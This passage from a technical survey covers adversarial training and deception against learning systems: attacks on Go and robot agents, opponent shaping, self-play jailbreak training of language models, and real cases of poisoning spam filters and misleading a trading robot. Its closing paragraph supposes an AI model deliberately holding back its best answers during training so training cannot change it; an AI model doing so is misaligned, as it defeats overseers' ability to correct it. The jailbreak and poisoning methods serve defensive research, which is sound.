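Most of the methods so far need a game small enough to analyse. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, and nobody can list everything a user might type to a chatbot. In games like these, practitioners let a program learn how to beat the defender, then train the defender on the attacks the program finds. This requires no list of attacker types and no manipulation budget, but the defender only practises against those attacks.

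In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts its strategy to make winning moves more likely, so its opponent improves along with it. In adversarial training, a separate attacker practises against a frozen copy of the defender until it wins often. The defender then trains against that attacker, and the cycle can repeat. Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, argues for training both sides together. An attacker that practises against a fixed model keeps finding the same few exploits, but it has to look for new ones if the defender patches each exploit immediately.

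An attacker can exploit the mistakes of a defender that has finished training. It can also take part in the training and behave so that the defender learns the wrong strategy, which is closer to the deception in earlier sections. Researchers have mostly studied the first kind of attack.

### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers for simulated robot games. The defenders had already trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps against a fixed defender and could observe the defender's actions but not the workings of its neural network.

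In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the time. The learned attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% of the time. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone wasn't enough.

The attack worked through what the runner saw. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. When they hid an ordinary blocker's position, the runner lost 78% of the time, up from 47%.

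Further training against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers. Training against both opponents mostly avoided this. However, new attackers trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original attacker had. They won by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have fixed the original confusion without making the runner hard to beat.

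### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially good at their games, and a stronger player might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

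The attackers learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Against KataGo without search, one attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe even when it was about to be captured. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

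Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had adopted the first in December 2022, starting a small share of the self-play games from hand-made positions that contained the ring attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the defender and the attacker took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether KataGo's design caused the vulnerability.

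The original ring attacker never beat the KataGo network trained on hand-made positions. New attackers did much better:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
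| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers used a variant of the ring attack. The attacker in the top row instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against.

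The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that a defender might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. Finding those attacks is the bottleneck. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests don't show whether the 2026 versions still have the weakness.

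### Steering a defender that is still learning

Opponent shaping is a technique for influencing what another player learns. Let θ stand for the numbers that set the defender's strategy and φ for those that set the attacker's. A defender who learns by small steps moves θ in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. A shaping attacker works out that step in advance and chooses its own step by what it will earn afterwards:

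$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,u^{d}(\theta,\phi),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi+\beta\,\nabla_\phi\,u^{a}(\theta',\phi).$$

Here α and β are step sizes, and ∇ gives the direction of fastest increase. Since θ′ depends on φ, the attacker accounts for how its behaviour changes the defender's next strategy. An ordinary learner would use θ in place of θ′ and ignore this effect.

Suppose both sides of the two-target game learn this way and neither announces a strategy. The defender guards A with probability *c*, and the attacker attacks A with probability *p*. The defender's payoff rises with *c* at a rate of 2*p* − 1, and the attacker's rises with *p* at a rate of 3 − 4*c*. Both rates are zero at *p* = 1/2 and *c* = 3/4, so two ordinary learners would stay there. A shaping attacker's rate has an extra term of −2α at that point, because attacking A less often draws the guard away from it.

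If the attacker lowers *p* to 0.45 and keeps it there, a defender with α = 0.1 reduces its coverage of A by 0.01 per step. After 25 steps, coverage has fallen to 1/2 and the attacker's payoff has risen from 0.75 to 0.95. This is a gradual version of how an attacker exploits a no-regret defender in the same game. An attacker that looks only one step ahead would return to A sooner, so practical methods often use a lookahead of several steps.

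*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tests a cruder kind of interference with learning. The attacker controls the environment instead of playing, and removes some of the defender's legal moves before the defender chooses. It learns which moves to remove while the defender trains by self-play. In a poker variant with 5,531 decision points, the defender lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove.

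The attacker does the most damage when it removes moves at decision points that come up often and where the best move is much better than the one left. In a smaller version of the game, Kujur compared this attacker with random removal at the same number of decision points. The defender lost 2.32 per hand against the attacker and 1.03 under random removal. One defender did not recover when it continued training without the missing moves. But the attacker also removed moves during the tests, so these losses may come as much from having fewer moves to choose from as from anything the defender learned wrongly. Restoring the moves before the test would separate the two effects.

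### Attackers that sabotage themselves

The simplest way to train an attacker is to reward it for the defender's losses. In a zero-sum game, this is what a real attacker wants anyway. In other games, it can produce an attacker that nobody would ever meet. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, give an example with these payoffs, the defender's first:

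| | Left | Right | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An attacker rewarded only for the defender's losses always plays Wreck. The defender then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the attacker also gives up payoff it could easily have had.

One remedy is to allow only attackers whose strategy is a best response to some strategy the defender might use. Left is a best response to Top, and Right to Bottom, but this rules out Wreck, which is never a best response. The most harmful remaining attacker plays Left and Right equally often. The defender can guarantee an average payoff of 1.5 against either action by playing Top a quarter of the time. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, since hurting the defender is already the attacker's best response.

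Rational Policy Gradient keeps the attacker rational by training it only to earn as much as it can with a practice partner, called a manipulator. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to choose its behaviour so that the attacker learns a strategy that hurts the defender. Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulator after training.

The method relies on manipulators that can steer another program's learning, so its tests are also evidence about deception during training. In one game, two players collect red or green coins, and both earn a point if their colours match. Lauffer and colleagues trained two learners, each with its own manipulator, and rewarded the manipulators more if the learners did badly together. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had taught one learner to collect red coins and the other green, though each learner was only trying to do well with its own partner.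 The manipulators had a large advantage because they could calculate how their behaviour would change the learner's next update. A real attacker would have to know or guess the learning rule to do this.

The method also finds weaknesses in players that have already been trained. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a cook trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an attacker trained by Rational Policy Gradient. The cook's strategy relied on both players moving clockwise around each other, but the attacker had learned to go anticlockwise, which would have worked well with a partner who did the same.

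Lauffer and colleagues then tested whether training against such attackers makes a defender more robust, using a version of the coin game in which the players can't see each other. Ordinary adversarial training failed because the attacker refused to collect coins, and the defender scored 0 throughout. With the restriction, the defender scored 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of rational attack. A defender trained by self-play scored 0.16 and 0.96 against the same attacks, so the restricted training helped only against the first.

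There is no proof that the method always produces rational attackers, and calculating the effect on future updates makes training slower. The method also leaves the defender unprepared for an attacker who will accept a loss to sabotage it. In the table above, this doesn't reduce the defender's payoff, because no strategy helps against Wreck, but in other games a prepared defender might be able to limit the damage.

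### Training language models to attack and defend

Several groups have applied this approach to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a language model give a harmful answer. The attacking model receives a request and rewords it, the defending model answers, and another model judges the result. Some requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues object that the attacker can win a zero-sum game by making the defender produce gibberish, which resembles the problem with Wreck (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, 2025). They instead train two separate models and reward the attacker for getting the defender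 to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *CHASE* (2026) also use separate models for the attacker and defender and update them in turn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* first trains the attacker on its own, because an untrained attacker loses so consistently that the defender learns little from it.

All three groups that report results here trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks from three standard sets that succeeded before and after training.

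| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 28 → 16 | 86 → 49 | 39 → 22 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 32 → 5 | 70 → 9 | 36 → 10 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 19 → 5 | 86 → 21 | 39 → 24 |

The improvement within each row is large. Small differences between the methods mean little, because the groups evaluated the same model differently and got different starting figures.

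Training the attacker as well as the defender seems to contribute to the defender's safety. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, 17% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded instead of 9%. In a larger model, Liu and colleagues found that 37% of attacks succeeded after training with a learning attacker, compared with 51% after training with a fixed set of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that training against a larger attacker produced a safer defender.

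Jaques's claim that joint training forces the attacker to find new attacks has mixed support. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker facing a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, but when both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30%. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' joint training, however, the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, and two techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the narrowness may be why the DAN prompts, which were unlike the attacks in training, still worked 24% of the time.

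Defenders also remain weaker against attacks they didn't train on. Paulus and colleagues' defender reduced the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites prompts in ordinary language, from 45% to 7%. It reduced the success rate of GCG, which uses unreadable strings of characters, only from 62% to 25%. An attack that plans a whole conversation still succeeded 62–80% of the time against Liu and colleagues' trained Qwen models, compared with 76–88% before training.

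Making a model safer can also make it less useful. Paulus and colleagues' training made Llama 3.1, another open model, much safer on most tests, but the share of harmless requests it answered on one test fell from 99% to 70%.

### Guarantees that need an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that only unsafe answers score below zero. Since the defender could refuse everything, its equilibrium score must be at least zero. If any prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the score below zero, contradicting that minimum.

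The guarantee covers prompts nobody has thought of yet, which is much more than training on examples can offer. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge, and the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one is difficult in practice, and their results suggest that their training didn't, since PAIR still succeeded against their trained Qwen models 11–19% of the time.

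Two learners can also keep adapting to each other in a cycle, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. Lauffer and colleagues observed this with adversarial training in the same game. Opponent shaping stopped the cycling once the manipulator looked more than about eight updates ahead, but that result falls far short of showing that training would stabilize in Go or in conversation.

A successful new attack proves that the defender had not reached an equilibrium, but a failed search for an attack is only weak evidence that it had, because the attacker may have stopped too early. In the nine-round Go experiment, some defenders looked strong because the attackers trained to beat them did poorly, but the last attacker beat all of those defenders.

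Developers can prevent an attacker from corrupting the defender's training by stopping training before the defender meets any real attackers. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it. But an attacker with access to a frozen model can practise against it for as long as it likes, as the Go attackers did. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenders that keep updating while an attacker searches for weaknesses. That would make the search harder but also give the attacker a chance to mislead the defender again. The language-model experiments don't test this risk, because they reward the attacker for the answers it gets now and not for what the defender will learn from them.

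## Whether real attackers pay to mislead, and what they must know

A defender has to worry about deception only if attackers are willing to give up something now for a better position later. Theorists usually assume they are. The evidence about real people comes from experiments, a court case and the records of email providers, most of which were produced for other purposes.

### People playing against patrols that learn

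Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, had online players act as poachers for five rounds over about two weeks. Each player saw a map of a park divided into 25 cells and guarded by nine rangers. The map showed the reward and penalty in each cell and the probability of meeting a ranger there, and the player chose one cell for a snare. After each round, the researchers refitted a behavioural model to the attacks so far and used it to plan the next patrols. They ran 20 versions of the experiment. Between 42 and 49 people started each one, and about 38 finished.

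The players reacted strongly to luck. After a successful attack, 75% of them chose a similar cell in the next round, but after a failure only 52% did. (Cells count as similar if they are close in coverage, animal numbers, penalty and distance from the player's starting point.) The players already knew the odds of meeting a ranger, so they should have learned little from one good or bad result.

In the first round, patrols always followed the maximin strategy. In the second, patrols planned with any of three existing models trained on the first round's attacks did significantly worse than maximin patrols. In one park layout, the defender scored −5.26 with a subjective-utility model and −0.18 with maximin. In another layout, that model took all five rounds to make up its early loss, and the other two models, including the one that PAWS first used, never did. Kar and colleagues blame the narrow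 range of the data rather than its quantity. The attackers had seen only a few combinations of coverage, animals and distance, so the data did not show how they would respond to the rest.

Their own model, SHARP, corrects its predictions for past results. If attacks on a certain kind of target succeed *s* times and fail *f* times in a round, the target's score for that round is

$$\frac{s-f}{s+f}.$$

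The average score over all rounds shifts the weights in the subjective utility, so that targets where attackers have done well look more attractive. In one of the paper's examples, a perfect score raises a target's utility from −0.29 to 0.855, which makes an attack there about three times as likely relative to an attack on any target whose utility stays the same. SHARP beat the other models in every round. An extended version, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), reports that SHARP also did best in experiments with wildlife security experts in an Indonesian national park.

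These poachers reacted to their last result rather than planning for the next patrols. But the experiment gave them little reason to plan ahead. They earned a bonus for each round's attack, and each player supplied only about one in forty of the attacks used to plan the next patrols. A player who chose a worse cell to mislead the model would have borne the whole loss and hardly changed the patrols.

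Attackers also get better with practice, which can look like deception. *Adversaries Wising Up* (Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues, 2016) tested 215 people and excluded 24 of them for failing a comprehension test. The players robbed stations in a simulated metro at least 50 times each, while two officers followed a fixed random patrol. Over the first 50 attacks, the players moved around less and concentrated more on the station with the best expected reward for the time it took. The players had no reason to mislead the officers, since the patrol never changed. An attacker who pretended to be careless at first and then stopped would leave a similar record, and in both cases a defender who fitted λ to the early attacks would underestimate λ.

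People do look ahead when they face a learner alone. In *Rage against the machines* (Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, 2010), people played over the internet against a computer program that followed one of five standard learning rules, without knowing which. They often tried to steer the program for their own later benefit, and every rule could be exploited except one that learned by copying.

The game was a duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms produce 4, each earns 16, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. A player who raises its output to 6 earns only 12 in that round. But if the program then best-responds, it cuts its output to 3, and the player earns 18 from then on. The player loses 4 in the first round and gains 2 in each later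 one, so it is ahead after three later rounds. A program that copied whichever firm had earned more would instead raise its output to 6, and the price would fall to zero.

A security experiment could measure patience in the same way by giving each attacker its own defender. In the two-target game, researchers could tell a random half of the attackers that the defender will learn from their attacks, and tell the rest that it won't. When A's coverage is 0.6, attacking B lowers an attacker's immediate payoff by 0.6. If 40% of the first group attack B, compared with 10% of the second, then about 30% of the first group are accepting that loss to mislead the defender. Varying the number of remaining rounds would show how much later gain attackers need in order to accept it.

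### Two traders and a pricing robot

In a Norwegian criminal case, two day traders used their own money to mislead a broker's trading robot. According to the supreme court's judgment (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), they had independently noticed a weakness in it. The robot offered to buy and sell certain shares all day, and made money by selling at a slightly higher price than it paid. Whenever somebody bought from it, it raised both prices, however few shares it had sold.

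The traders first bought a large block of shares at the normal price. They then made several small purchases at rising prices, mainly to move the robot's prices, and finally sold everything back at the higher price. Suppose the robot buys at 99 and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each purchase. A trader who buys 1,000 shares at 101, and then 10 each at 102, 103 and 104, has paid 104,090. The robot now buys at 103, so the trader can sell all 1,030 shares for 106,090. If the shares are really worth 100, the small purchases overpay by only 90 in total, but they bring a profit of 2,000. (The real robot lowered its prices again as the traders sold, so they earned less on the last shares.)

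The trick worked because buying 10 shares moved the price as much as buying 1,000. If moving the price by 1 in either direction had taken 1,000 shares, the trader would have had to buy 4,000 shares for 410,000 and would have got back only 406,000.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 episodes and the other with 30, over about four months. The traders made 243,000 and 156,442 kroner before fees, an average of between 5,000 and 6,000 per episode, though they sometimes lost money. The court thought their trades fitted the wording of the ban on misleading signals, but rejected the prosecution's appeal against their acquittal.

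So some people will pay to corrupt a learning signal if the reward comes quickly. Each episode usually took a few minutes, because another trader could break the pattern at any time. The case therefore doesn't show that anybody would accept losses for months to change a patrol schedule.

### Bidders who may be holding back

Long-term deception may be more likely among advertisers, because they meet the same seller thousands of times and a perfectly patient advertiser could hold down any seller's revenue. However, it is hard to tell from bids alone whether an advertiser is bidding less than the ad slot is worth to it.

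Hartline describes a method for inferring bidders' preferences without assuming that they play an equilibrium. It finds every combination of value and regret that fits a bidder's record. Suppose an advertiser refuses a 30-cent slot a hundred times. That record fits an advertiser who values the slot at 30 cents or less and has no regret. It also fits one who values the slot at 80 cents and has passed up 50 cents each time, perhaps to bring the price down. The finding that most bidders on Bing behaved consistently with no-regret learning doesn't show that they bid honestly, because a bidder who always acted as if its value were lower would pass the same test.

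A seller that can observe what advertisers earn per click could learn more from that. It could also promise some randomly chosen bidders that their future prices won't depend on their bids. If those bidders then bid more than the others, the others have probably been holding down their bids, at least if everybody believes the promise.

### False votes on spam

The clearest reports of deliberate tampering come from email. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) explains that Gmail gives each source of mail a reputation, based partly on how often users click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". A spammer with enough accounts can use the same buttons to influence that reputation. Drawing on experience of Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate.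 Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Other providers had encountered the tactic earlier. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to cast "not spam" votes from hijacked accounts, which let their addresses keep sending for longer. In 2010, Microsoft sued an alleged spammer who had sent mail to Hotmail users, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). An associate had argued that the messages were welcome because many users had moved them out of their junk folders, but the defendant had allegedly created those users' accounts himself. If so, an earlier settlement in which he agreed to pay Microsoft $2 million had not deterred him.

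These votes are almost certainly meant to mislead, since a spammer has little else to gain by moving its own mail out of a junk folder. Their cost is less clear. A false vote doesn't reduce the income from spam, so it isn't the kind of sacrifice a patient attacker makes in a security game. But the spammer needs accounts to vote with. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers created thousands of them automatically and got other people, sometimes unwittingly, to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this. Bursztein mentions a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. A spammer who hijacks accounts passes part of the cost on to the accounts' owners.

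Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to the training data. Suppose a filter learns from a million honest reports and a spammer wants to supply 5% of the total. The spammer needs about 53,000 false reports, which a single account could send without a limit. With a limit of ten reports per account, the spammer needs about 5,300 accounts. The limit also helps the defender choose a realistic manipulation budget, because accounts have a market price and the defender can estimate what the spammer would pay.

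Bursztein also advises developers to compare each new filter with the previous one and to test it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages before release. None of these reports includes the number of false votes used in an attack, their cost, or how much they changed the filter. A provider could estimate the effect on the filter by retraining it without the suspicious votes and measuring how much more spam it catches. It could roughly estimate what the spammer paid by multiplying the number of accounts involved by the market price of an account.

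Some attackers also put effort into misleading defenders about who is responsible. Bursztein reports countless cases in which attackers bought or generated fake approval for innocent people's content, either to hide their own tracks or to get those people penalised. This is closer to deception through the attacker's own moves, since the fake approval really exists and the defender's mistake is about who wanted it.

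### What an attacker has to know

Most theoretical results on deception assume the attacker knows the defender's learning rule. Real attackers often have to work it out, but this may not take long. The Norwegian traders discovered the robot's rule by watching its orders and trades. According to Information Age, one of them told a newspaper that the robot's behaviour became clear after a few trades against it. The players in Duersch and colleagues' experiment also managed without knowing which rule they faced.

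Spammers test their messages too. Taylor and colleagues explain that Gmail could help its users find wrongly filtered mail by sorting the spam folder from most to least suspicious. But the order would also help spammers who regularly check whether their messages get through. For the same reason, Bursztein suggests giving attackers as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often they can test the system. But such limits also encourage attackers to acquire more accounts.

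Simulations from 2022 suggest that a little uncertainty doesn't hurt a deceiver much. The attacker imitates a particular λ, as in the earlier studies of pretended carelessness, but the defender's estimate may land anywhere within a fixed distance of that value, for instance because rangers don't find every snare. The attacker therefore chooses the λ with the highest worst-case payoff. Over 50 runs per setting, attackers who deceived an unsuspecting defender earned 61% more than honest ones, and uncertainty reduced the deceivers' payoff by only 4%. In games with 60 targets, the payoff fell roughly linearly as the range of possible estimates widened.

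The effect may be small because the defender's best coverage often changes slowly with λ, as it does in the two-target game. The simulated attackers also knew almost everything else, including which model the defender was fitting. In Nguyen and Sinha's experiments, an attacker that guessed the wrong model could lose most of its gain. A defender relying on secrecy should therefore hide the kind of model it uses, since noise in its estimates gives little protection.

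The 2022 study also derives the best policy for a defender who expects deception, which needs only two patrol plans. The defender uses one plan if its estimate of λ is below a certain threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the defender uses a harsher plan that leaves the attacker with less. The attacker then does best to keep its apparent λ low enough to avoid the harsher plan. The threshold allows for possible error in the estimate, and the study proves that the defender can't improve on this policy even if it knows more about how its estimates go wrong. In the simulations, the policy significantly raised the defender's payoff against a deceptive attacker.

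A provider could measure how much secrecy protects it by delaying feedback to a random subset of suspected spammers and comparing how soon their later messages get through with how soon the others' do. If the delay makes little difference, the provider should assume that attackers will learn its rule.

### One attacker or many

Even a patient and well-informed attacker may not bother to mislead the defender if others would share the benefit. There is little direct evidence on this, but a simple example shows why. Suppose a ranger service pools data on attacks by 40 poachers, who all have the payoffs in the two-target game. If they all pretended that the targets were equally valuable, each would gain 3/4 on every later attack. If the effect is proportional to the number of liars, a single liar adds only about 0.019 to each poacher's payoff per later attack. If lying lowers the liar's own payoff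 by 0.6, the liar must make 32 more attacks to recover the loss.

The same lie would be worthwhile for a gang leader who took the proceeds of all 40 poachers. It would bring in 0.75 the next time they all attacked, which already exceeds the cost. The number of attackers therefore matters less than the number of separate parties who keep the gains. An email provider may mistake thousands of accounts voting "not spam" for separate users when they all belong to one spammer.

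Crowds can also act together without being paid. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in 2017 by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. Each rating took little effort and the participants presumably enjoyed the campaign, so they had little reason to leave the work to others. The argument that attackers will leave the work to others because the benefits are shared is more convincing when lying takes a lot of effort or money and the only reward is a weaker defence.

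Kar and colleagues' poaching game could test whether one person who controls many attackers is more likely to mislead the defender than many people acting separately. One version would give each of 40 people a single poacher, and the other would give one person all 40. If only the person with 40 poachers gives up good cells to change the next patrols, a defender facing many independent attackers can trust its data more. In the field, investigators could check whether the suspicious attacks or votes all help the same party.

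An AI model in training may also have a reason to give up reward. It could hold back its best answers so that training doesn't change how it behaves, and it wouldn't have to share the benefit. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, raises this possibility and leaves open whether it happens in practice.
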